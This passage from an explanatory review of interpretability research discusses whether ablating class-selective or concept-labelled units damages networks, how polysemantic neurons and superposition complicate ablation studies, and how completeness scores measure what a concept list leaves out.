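Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying such units one at a time may mislead researchers. They also noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as shapes and textures, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for those.

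In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in AlexNet and VGG-19, two classifiers trained on ImageNet. They removed, one at a time, the 4,096 units in each of two layers near the output. In the earlier layer, the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19. In the later layer, it was about −0.1 for both.

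Removing some selective units even improved the network's overall performance. Kanda and colleagues examined 597 of these units in AlexNet. Removing one typically made the network slightly worse at the unit's preferred class and slightly better at the rest. The improvement on the rest was almost guaranteed, because they had picked units whose removal helped overall, and one class out of 1,000 has little effect on overall performance. The harm to the preferred class is more informative because the selection didn't require it.

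All these effects were small. Removing the median unit from the earlier AlexNet layer raised the loss by about 0.05%. "Unselective" is also relative here, since Kanda and colleagues' example of an unselective unit scored 0.71.

### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that most of what a unit does is not visible in average accuracy. They removed single units from AlexNet and ResNet18 and measured accuracy separately for every class. One unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 scene types responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. More than half of the units in the same layer each lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points when removed.

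The largest of 365 changes will look impressive even if all are noise, so these numbers need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation, as in the earlier test of spread-out codes, and removed the resulting blended units one at a time. This damaged the worst-hit classes less than removing real units did, so the concentrated damage isn't just a result of picking the largest number from a long list.

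Class selectivity predicted quite well how much removing a unit would hurt the worst-hit class, and removing more selective units hurt it more. But Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less than removing less selective ones.

Both findings can be true of the same network. Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten equally common classes, five of which are vehicles. One unit has an average activation of 5 on zebras and 0 on everything else. Another responds to wheels, averaging 4 on each vehicle class and 0 on the other five. For the wheel unit, a is 4 and b is 16/9, or 1.78, so its selectivity is 2.22/5.78, or 0.38. Suppose also that removing the zebra unit lowers accuracy on zebras by 40 points, and removing the wheel unit lowers accuracy on each vehicle class by 20 points.

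| Unit | Class selectivity | Loss in the worst-hit class | Loss over all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1.00 | 40 points | 4 points |
| Wheel | 0.38 | 20 points | 10 points |

The selective unit matters more by one measure but less by the other. The wheel unit detects wheels perfectly, but its class selectivity is low because "wheel" isn't a class.

The ski-resort experiment shows how much the two kinds of measure can differ. Bau and colleagues ranked all 512 units in the layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's recognition of ski resorts in the training images. They then removed the 20 most important units, restored them, and removed the other 492. Each time, they tested the network on separate images, so that accidents of the training images could not inflate the result.

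| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Choosing among all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Removing 96% of the layer lowers accuracy on ski resorts by only 3.7 points, but it almost destroys the network's ability to name scenes in general. A study that scored only ski resorts would therefore find those units nearly dispensable. Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for every class. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

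The researchers also counted how many classes had each unit among their top four. The 365 classes have 1,460 top-four places in total, so the average unit holds just under three. Units that held more places matched their best concept more closely. For example, a snow detector that helps with several types of scene would have fairly low class selectivity, even though it matches a listed concept well.

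The concept scores themselves contain some error. Bau and colleagues took object outlines from a segmentation model, not from people. The model's outlines had an average IoU with the correct ones of only 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. Some units may have matched a concept poorly because the model's outlines of that concept were inaccurate.

In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues removed units from a network that generates pictures of churches. They picked the 20 units in one layer that best matched "tree" and set them to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed as they were, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. This is good evidence that the units help to draw trees. But they used the same label to choose the units and to measure the effect, so the 53.3% figure doesn't measure what else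 the units might do. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must help to draw trees too.

### Do networks need selective units at all?

Ablation can show whether a trained network depends on a unit, but not whether the network had to learn units of that kind. During training, every other unit adapted to the one that the experimenter later removes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

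loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 copies of a network for each setting. For ResNet18 on a reduced version of ImageNet, the results were:

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as with ordinary training |

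Accuracy fell below the ordinary level only when the penalty on selectivity was even stronger. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 lost about 2% of its accuracy when selectivity fell to a twentieth of its normal level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

The penalty applies to single units, so a network might still encode the same class information in combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most class-selective combinations and found that the penalty had made these less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it had little effect.

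These networks evidently don't need much class selectivity, but they may still need units that detect particular things. A unit that detects a texture common to every class has a class selectivity near zero, so the penalty hardly affects it. A network with almost no class selectivity could therefore still contain many units that match visual concepts.

Ordinary networks may develop class-selective units because these help early in training, even if the trained network mostly doesn't need them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50, a larger network, as it learned to classify ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell within a few epochs in all but the last group of layers. Penalising selectivity from the start hurt the final network,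 but penalising it from the fifth epoch made little difference.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many of the selective units in a trained network are leftovers from early training. They removed units from most to least selective. This did less damage than random removal in the early and middle layers, but more in the last group of layers, which feeds directly into the choice of a class. If this conclusion is right, many selective units are less important, and a longer list of concepts would not change that.

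### The easiest units to read may not be the most damaging to lose

Most of these studies removed units one at a time, so duplicates elsewhere in the network could have hidden some of the damage. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed whole groups of units from AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. For each class they studied, they sorted a layer's units into 16 equal-sized groups based on how much more strongly each unit responded to that class than to others and how active it was on average.

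For each group of units, the researchers trained a linear probe to recognise the class from the group's activations. They then set all of those activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

Probing and removal often picked out different groups of units. The probes did best with units that responded much more strongly to the class than to others, and with units that responded much more weakly to it. Removing the weakly responding units had no effect on the network's recognition of the class. In all four networks, removing the units that were both highly selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, removing this group pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. For the junco, a small bird, removing any one group from any layer lowered the ranking by no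 more than 60 places.

Part of this mismatch probably comes from the method. A unit that barely activates on bookcases is already close to zero on those images, so setting it to zero changes little. The unit may still help prevent the network from labelling other images "bookcase", but Hayne and colleagues scored each removal only on photographs of the class itself. Setting a very active unit to zero is also a larger change than setting a barely active one to zero, which could partly explain why activity mattered. A comparison with mean or resample ablation would help separate these effects from the units' real roles.

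Even so, a good probe score poorly predicts the damage from removing units. Antverg and Belinkov found much the same in their experiments on a language model.

### Are output classes too short a list?

One way to reconcile the conflicting results is to treat the output classes as a narrow concept inventory. On this reading, many units with low class selectivity encode a part, texture or object that several classes share, as the invented wheel unit does. Others encode nothing useful, so the unselective group is a mixture, like the unlabelled units in the 100-unit layer. Removing a shared detector does a little damage to each of several classes, which adds up to a larger overall loss than removing a unit that serves only one class.

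Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes match visual concepts best. Zhou and colleagues found that a unit's close match with a visual concept predicted damage to the worst-hit class when the unit was removed, but less strongly than its class selectivity did. They took this as a sign that units which match concepts contribute to many classes.

Leavitt and Morcos report that Ukita (2018) measured how selectively units respond to the orientation of edges instead of to classes, and found that removing highly orientation-selective units hurt accuracy more than removing less selective ones. According to *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018), the effect appeared in early layers, where Morcos and colleagues found the strongest evidence against the importance of class-selective units. The networks differed, so this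 is not a controlled comparison, but selective units in early layers looked important when the list of concepts contained orientations and unimportant when it contained classes.

Other results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Morcos and colleagues repeated their analysis with *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. This measure should account for shared detectors. In the ten-class example, the wheel unit provides 1 bit of information about the class, while the zebra unit provides only 0.47 bits. If unselective units were mostly like the wheel unit, mutual information should be a good predictor of the damage caused by removing a unit. They found that it was generally a poor predictor too.

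The narrow-list reading is still consistent with this result if many units help only in combination with others, like the brightness unit in the staircase example. Amjad and colleagues give an extreme case with two units that are each on half the time, where the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on. Each unit alone has zero mutual information with the class, but removing either one reduces the network to guessing.

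A longer list of concepts doesn't always reverse the result, either. Zhou and colleagues also scored units against 1,198 visual concepts. Removing units that matched these concepts poorly tended to reduce overall accuracy more, as did removing units with low class selectivity. So in this experiment, the units that neither a class nor a concept explained well did more damage on average when removed. The list may still have been too short, but this is only a guess unless someone names the missing concepts.

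A short list also doesn't explain why removing a selective unit sometimes improves performance on other classes. If the zebra unit is also weakly active on striped shirts, it may push the network towards the wrong answer, and removing it would help. This effect comes from how the network uses the unit and would occur whatever the list contained.

### Differences between layers

Amjad and colleagues offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve missing concepts. They trained small networks without convolutional layers on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, then removed units cumulatively in order of their scores, averaging the results over at least 35 copies of each network. When they ranked units across the whole network, those with a lot of information about the class seemed no more important than others, and sometimes less. But the more informative and selective units were generally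 the more important ones when they ranked each layer separately.

Such a reversal is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.3, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 5 points, respectively. Two units in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.9, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more selective unit matters more within each layer, but selective units seem to matter less across the whole network because early layers tend to have unselective units and to be more sensitive to damage.

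This probably accounts for part of the dispute. It may also explain why removing units that matched concepts poorly tended to do more overall damage in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, since that correlation pooled units from the whole network. But it can't account for everything, because Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately and still found a negative relationship in early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks. Kanda and colleagues also found negative correlations within single layers.

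The training method may explain some of the disagreement. Amjad and colleagues found only weak positive correlations in networks trained with *batch normalisation*, a common technique that rescales activations during training. Morcos and colleagues used it in their CIFAR-10 networks. They also found that it makes units less selective for single classes but more informative about classes in general. Zhou and colleagues found that *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, can spread class information so widely that removing any one unit does much less harm to the class it affects most.

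### Testing features instead of classes

If the narrow-list reading is right, unselective units will turn out to be selective for something else, and removing them will damage whatever depends on it. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos describe a suitable test. If single units that detect curves matter, removing them should hurt the recognition of round objects in proportion to each unit's selectivity for curves. If the network instead relies on combinations of units to detect curves, removing such a combination should do more damage than removing any single unit.

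Two later experiments ran similar tests on other features. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* used one set of images to find groups of units that respond selectively to faces, then silenced them and measured the effect on recognition. Stronger responses before silencing tended to go with larger deficits (correlations between −0.54 and −0.61, negative because recognition got worse). Selectivity for a broad category such as faces can therefore predict damage quite well, at least for groups of units.

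*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* ranked first-layer units by their sensitivity to colour and to fine detail, both in ordinary networks and in networks whose training imitated the development of human vision. The effects of removing the least and the most colour-sensitive units differed more in the networks with developmental training. The importance of a type of unit therefore depends on how the network learned, even when the list of concepts and the layer stay the same.

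Researchers who used lists of linguistic features to study older language models also got mixed results. Leavitt and Morcos describe one study in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective units, and another in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected the model's ability to recognise sentiment.

None of the image classifiers in this dispute was a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, so a correlation such as −0.428 is a historical result about those networks, not an estimate for current ones. Wilam's 2026 experiment on Python constructs did use a transformer. Its results agree with what Zhou and colleagues found for single classes, but it leaves open how much the model depends on neurons that don't respond to any particular construct.

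## How often does one unit carry several concepts?

The neurons that Wilam matched to Python constructs could also encode concepts that nobody tested, and removing them would then damage those concepts too. If few units are like this, a unit's label fairly describes what an ablation removes, but if most are, part of the loss that a study attributes to "tree" comes from concepts missing from the list, and labelled units need as much caution as unlabelled ones.

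A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is *polysemantic*. For example, a single neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

### Two units, three concepts

The usual explanation for units that carry several concepts is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept has a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across several units, and these directions overlap.

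Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three concepts. A tree produces activations of (1, 0), a dog (0, 1) and a staircase (0.6, 0.8). Later layers score each concept and pick the one with the highest score. To get a concept's score, they multiply each activation by the matching number in that concept's pattern and add the results, so the staircase score is 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2.

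| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Tree score | Dog score | Staircase score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Staircase | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Tree and dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Staircase, unit 1 set to zero | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The network identifies a tree, a dog or a staircase correctly in every photograph that contains only one of them. It misidentifies a tree and a dog together as a staircase, so this kind of storage suits concepts that rarely occur together.

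Now suppose a researcher's inventory contains "tree" and "dog" but not "staircase". Unit 1 exceeds 0.9 only on photographs with trees, so the probe finds a perfect tree detector. By the same test, unit 2 is a perfect dog detector. When the researcher sets unit 1 to zero, the network stops recognising trees and also starts classifying staircases as dogs. A study that scores only photographs of trees and dogs will detect the failure on trees but not the one on staircases. Both labels are correct, and the layer has no unlabelled unit that might lead the researcher to suspect a missing concept.

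*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains that units can be polysemantic without superposition. If two units store only two concepts, one as tree + dog and the other as tree − dog, both units are mixed even though the layer has as many units as concepts. Adding and subtracting the activations separates the concepts again. With three concepts in two units, no change of axes can give each concept its own unit. The distinction matters little when ablating a single unit, because in both cases the ablation also affects concepts other than the one in the unit's label.

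### Why many researchers expect mixing

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in large language models, and until recently few people in the field would have disagreed. The early counts were discouraging. According to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), Anthropic's 2023 study of a small language model scored neurons out of 14 on a rubric, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

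Changing a network's design could make its neurons easier to interpret. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an experiment with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation, in which the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%. The change may also have made some of the remaining features even harder to find.

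These figures count neurons that people or automated tools failed to explain, which isn't the same as counting neurons that mix concepts. A rater may fail to explain a neuron because it mixes concepts, or because it responds to a single concept the rater didn't think of. Mu and Andreas's unit for vertical rails looked like a mixture until they inspected it, and they judged that at most 40 of the 128 units they inspected could be arbitrary mixtures.

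### The case that neurons are cleaner than they look

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Many researchers had switched to *sparse autoencoders*, second networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the original neurons were any worse than these features.

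The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on that choice and then ran two checks. First, they kept only the top-ranked neurons and set the others to their means, which would ideally leave the model's preference for the right verb as strong as before. Then they removed only the top-ranked neurons, which would ideally eliminate that preference. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both checks, roughly the same as the number of autoencoder features needed.

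This shows that one task depends on few neurons, but it does not rule out that those neurons also contribute to other tasks. Arora and colleagues scored the removals on verb agreement, so a neuron that also helps with dates or French spelling would have passed both checks.

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate *poles*. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and only about 2–4% were hard to explain.

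Cammarata also thinks the field misread its original evidence for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in Inception v1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, which they took for superposition. If the dog neurons stored the car feature, some later neuron should combine them to recover it, but Cammarata now reports that none does. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. A shortage of neurons therefore can't have been the main reason they were hard to interpret.

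Smaller versions of the improved network also kept unrelated concepts in separate neurons, but their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car. This makes the network easier to understand but does little to isolate the effects of ablation. If the inventory lists "taxi" and a small network has only a general car neuron, removing the best match for "taxi" will also harm the recognition of ambulances.

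In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that most neurons have either one *mode*, a group of similar computational roles, or one mode that matters far more than the rest. They also described each neuron they tested and gave the description to a second model, which could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

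A test like that can miss rare concepts. Suppose it uses 50 passages that activate a neuron and 50 random ones, and only one of the first 50 belongs to a second concept. A description that omits the second concept can still score 99%. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also activates, rarely, on tornadoes, and they state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The other 27% could reflect concepts missing from the description, or the simulation could have misjudged how strongly the neuron responds to the concepts it does list.

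Critics have started with a different part of the argument, the report by Tigges and colleagues that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons each model needed per token (a word or piece of a word). In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

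If a model needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token, then the average neuron is needed on 21.5% of tokens. That is far too often for a neuron that only recognises something like the *Titanic*. The figure doesn't refute Cammarata's 90%, because some neurons have broad roles, and a minority that are needed on nearly every token could raise the average. But it allows for neurons doing a lot that their main role doesn't describe. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

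A simpler reason not to apply the 90% figure to ablation studies is that it counts poles, while setting a neuron to zero removes both its positive and negative poles. If the two poles were independent, only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and even those neurons could have two jobs, one at each pole. To remove only one job, an experimenter has to clamp only the positive or only the negative activations.

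### When are two concepts unrelated?

Any count of polysemantic neurons needs a rule for when two things are one concept. Oikarinen and colleagues' unit for cats and dogs counts as carrying one concept if the concept list includes "pet" and two if it doesn't.

Cammarata has no fixed rule and warns that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on "what you view as 'one thing'". The *Titanic* neuron, for instance, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other responses looked unrelated because the labelling tool examined only the preceding text, but they were predictions that the next word was "boat". Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron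 could reasonably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's activations by their role in the network. They trace which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later ones use its output, then group activations with similar connections into modes. Texts about quite different subjects can belong to the same mode. The grouping doesn't need a list of concepts in advance, but someone still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be and describe what they have in common.

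In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain that a neuron of this type always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running internal state. Its contribution therefore lies along one line whatever makes it fire, which makes the low figure less surprising.

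One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron carries two concepts if classified by its inputs, computer security and the New Testament, but only one if classified by its output. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap interpret these vectors with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The J-lens outputs tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the inventory of concepts is the model's vocabulary. This inventory is far longer than "tree", "car" and "dog", but a contribution that no token expresses may still look like noise or like the closest concept that a token does express.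 Deciding that two of the tokens are unrelated also requires judging what belongs together.

So the low counts of 2026 and the high counts of 2023 partly measure different things. A neuron's inputs often seem unrelated, but its outputs rarely do. Both matter in an ablation study, because removing the "John" neuron removes its contribution to both facts, even if everyone agrees that it has a single job. An inventory with "Gospels" but not "password cracking" would cover only one of them. The damage may be slight, since Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed. But whether two concepts are related does not affect whether both are in the inventory. The "do it yourself" neuron would cause the same problem for a researcher who had listed only "iy".

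### Damage to concepts that were not the target

Direct evidence of such damage comes from experiments that remove the units chosen for one concept and then test the model on other concepts. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and texts labelled with six emotions in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025). For each emotion, they made separate rankings of the units in a layer by linear probe weights, difference in average activation and highest activation. They then set the activations of the top 30% to zero. The table gives the changes in accuracy for two of the emotions, in percentage points.

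| Target | Ranking method | Target emotion | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First emotion | Probe weights | +1.7 | −34.7 |
| First emotion | Difference in averages | −57.0 | −5.2 |
| First emotion | Highest activation | −77.6 | −2.9 |
| Second emotion | Highest activation | −58.7 | −30.1 |

In the first row, the ablation left the target emotion intact but severely impaired all the others. A researcher who had listed only the target would have concluded that the units were unimportant. The last row shows the more familiar case, in which the ablation impaired the target most but also substantially impaired the others.

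Haider and colleagues attribute the damage to other emotions to polysemantic units, and some of it probably does come from them. But removing 30% of a layer at once could cause such damage even if every unit encoded only one concept. Their other evidence for mixing is weaker. When they took the most active 30% of units for positive film reviews and for negative ones, the two sets overlapped by more than 60%, where random sets would overlap by about 30%. A unit that is highly active on every text would appear in both sets without encoding anything about whether a review is positive or negative. Unit 675, one of their examples of a polysemantic neuron, has completely overlapping activations for all four categories of news story, so by itself it carries almost no information about which category a story belongs to.

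The answer also depends on the unit studied. Haider and colleagues removed components of the hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next. Cammarata, Tigges and Arora all studied neurons inside the MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from those neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the blocks' outputs, probably because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which favors aligning concepts with individual neurons. Nothing similar favors aligning concepts with components of the hidden state, so each component can carry a mix of many concepts even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

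In image generators, retraining a model to remove a concept can cause similar harm. Mansi and colleagues attribute this to *catastrophic interference*, in which changes meant for an unsafe concept also disturb nearby concepts in the model's internal space. This is weaker evidence about single neurons than ablation would provide, because retraining can alter many weights at once. The targeted concept can also remain in the model. In Part 2 of their work, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a language model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead.

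### Removing one range of a unit's activations

If a unit responds to two concepts at different strengths, an experimenter may be able to remove one and spare the other. Haider and colleagues calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a unit's activations on texts about the target concept. They then set the unit to zero only when its activation lies between

μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ.

Suppose a unit's activation averages 4 on sports stories and 8 on business stories, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. The range for sports runs from 3 to 5, so range-limited ablation removes the unit's response to sports stories and leaves its response to business stories intact. If business stories averaged 5 instead, about half of them would fall inside the range, and ablation would remove the unit's response to those too.

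Haider and colleagues compared this with full ablation on encyclopedia articles in 14 categories (DBPedia-14) and news stories in four (AG-News). They selected 50% of the units in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. These are the average losses of accuracy in percentage points:

| Model and texts | Target, full | Target, range | Others, full | Others, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
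| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

The target columns are similar almost by design, because the range covers about 99% of the target's activations if they follow a bell curve. In GPT-2, limiting the range removed nine-tenths of the damage to the other encyclopedia categories, so many of its units must respond to different categories at noticeably different strengths. In Llama, the other categories still lost two-thirds of their accuracy even with the limited range. Limiting the range also made the damage worse for GPT-2 on news stories, where the average probability that the model gave to the right answer in the other categories fell by 22.3 points, compared with 16.3 under full ablation.

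Haider and colleagues could measure the harm to these other categories because all of them were on the list. Whether the method spares a concept without labels is a matter of luck. In the two-unit layer, unit 1 averages 1 on trees and 0.6 on staircases. If its activations on trees have a standard deviation of 0.1, the range runs from 0.75 to 1.25 and excludes staircases. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the range starts at 0.5, and removing trees causes staircases to be classified as dogs again.

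## How can one measure what a list of concepts leaves out?

Researchers can rely less on luck if they know roughly how much of a network's behaviour their list fails to cover. They can't count missing concepts directly, so they test how well an input's listed concepts alone predict what the network does. The better the prediction, the greater the list's *completeness*.

### The completeness score

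Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a number:

1. Choose a layer of the network and represent each concept as a direction in that layer's activations.
2. For each input, compute how strongly the activations point in each concept's direction. Set weak scores to zero.
3. Train a small second network to turn these concept scores back into activations.
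4. Run the rest of the original network, unchanged, on the rebuilt activations and measure its accuracy.

The score is

completeness = (recovered accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

If accuracy is 0.80 for the original network, 0.62 with the rebuilt activations and 0.10 for guessing, completeness is (0.62 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.52/0.70, or about 0.74. Dividing 0.62 by 0.80 would give 0.78, which is too high because it includes accuracy that guessing alone would achieve.

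Testing concepts one at a time can't replace measuring the completeness of the whole list. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that several listed concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the most important one is missing. They suggest labelling more concepts if completeness is too low.

One can't tell from the score how many concepts are missing, though. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that checks whether an odd number of properties are present. If there are ten independent properties, each present half the time, a list of nine has a completeness of 0, because the tenth changes the answer half the time and predictions from the other nine are no better than guessing.

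A very short list can also score well. Yeh and colleagues' method found four concepts in a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. The four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Two of them contained negative phrases and the other two contained mostly positive ones. These concepts are nearly enough to sort the reviews, but the network could still encode many other things about them.

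### Explaining the network's own choices

The completeness score compares predictions with the correct answers, so it can miss disagreements between the network and the rebuilt version. Suppose the network is right on photographs 1 to 80 out of 100, and the rebuilt version is right on photographs 21 to 100. The list scores a perfect 1, but the two agree on only 60 photographs.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, avoid this by predicting the network's own choices, whether right or wrong. They also use yes-or-no labels from people instead of scores computed from activations. Their method works as follows:

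1. Run the network on labelled images and record the class it chooses for each.
2. Train a linear model to predict these choices from the labels alone, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at zero. The share it predicts correctly is the share that the labels explain.
3. Keep that model fixed and add a second linear model that uses the network's last activations before the output, but only along a few directions.
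4. Add directions until the share explained stops rising much.

The order matters. If researchers trained both models together, the second could copy the network's output layer and ignore the labels.

Ramaswamy and colleagues applied this to a scene classifier, using photographs and 112 labelled objects and parts from ADE20k. They also measured how well a linear model could predict the classifier's choices from all of its activations, as a practical ceiling. When the classifier only had to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, six concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) explained 95.7% of its choices, close to the 97.7% predicted from all the activations.

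The labels did much worse when the network chose among 16 groups of scenes. The linear model using 29 concepts explained 46.2% of the choices, against a ceiling of 78.0%. It recovered 99% of the network's choices of "home or hotel" but none of its choices in seven other groups, including indoor sports and industrial sites. Adding four extra directions raised the share explained to over 70%, and adding eight raised it to over 75%.

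The labels can still be informative about groups with a recovery rate of zero. The model for indoor sports learned that sky counts against that group, but indoor sports never came out as the most likely group. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to an imbalance in ADE20k, which has more images from groups such as homes and hotels. The 46.2% also includes any matches that come from favouring common groups, because ELUDE, unlike the completeness score, doesn't correct for chance.

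For all 365 scene types, Ramaswamy and colleagues used a longer list of 660 concepts. The network predicted 121 of these types more than 25 times each. The labels alone never recovered 46 of the 121, including arcades and hotel exteriors, and recovered only eight of them over 80% of the time. Adding 32 directions raised the share of all predictions explained to over 65%, and adding 64 raised it to over 70%.

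Ramaswamy and colleagues then looked at the photographs with the highest and lowest values along each extra direction. Some sets had a clear theme, such as castle-like buildings, people eating, golf courses, bowling alleys or shop windows, which La Rosa and Gilpin also found missing from ADE20k. Researchers can add such concepts to the list and repeat the analysis, which should leave less for the extra directions to explain. But each direction blends activations from the whole layer, so finding out what a single unit encodes requires other methods. When there are few directions, a single direction can also mix several themes.

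### A limit on incompleteness

Both methods train a model to recover what it can from the concepts, so a poorly trained model makes the list look less complete than it is. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) instead proves an upper limit on incompleteness.

Their proof concerns a *concept autoencoder*, which has an encoder that turns a layer's activations into concept scores and a decoder that turns the scores back into activations. It involves three errors, each the square root of an average squared difference over the same inputs:

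- The *reconstruction error* R compares the decoded activations with the originals.
- The *fidelity error* F compares the network's outputs on the decoded activations with its original outputs.
- The *incompleteness* M is the lowest output error that any function of the concept scores could achieve.

The result is

M ≤ F ≤ L × R.

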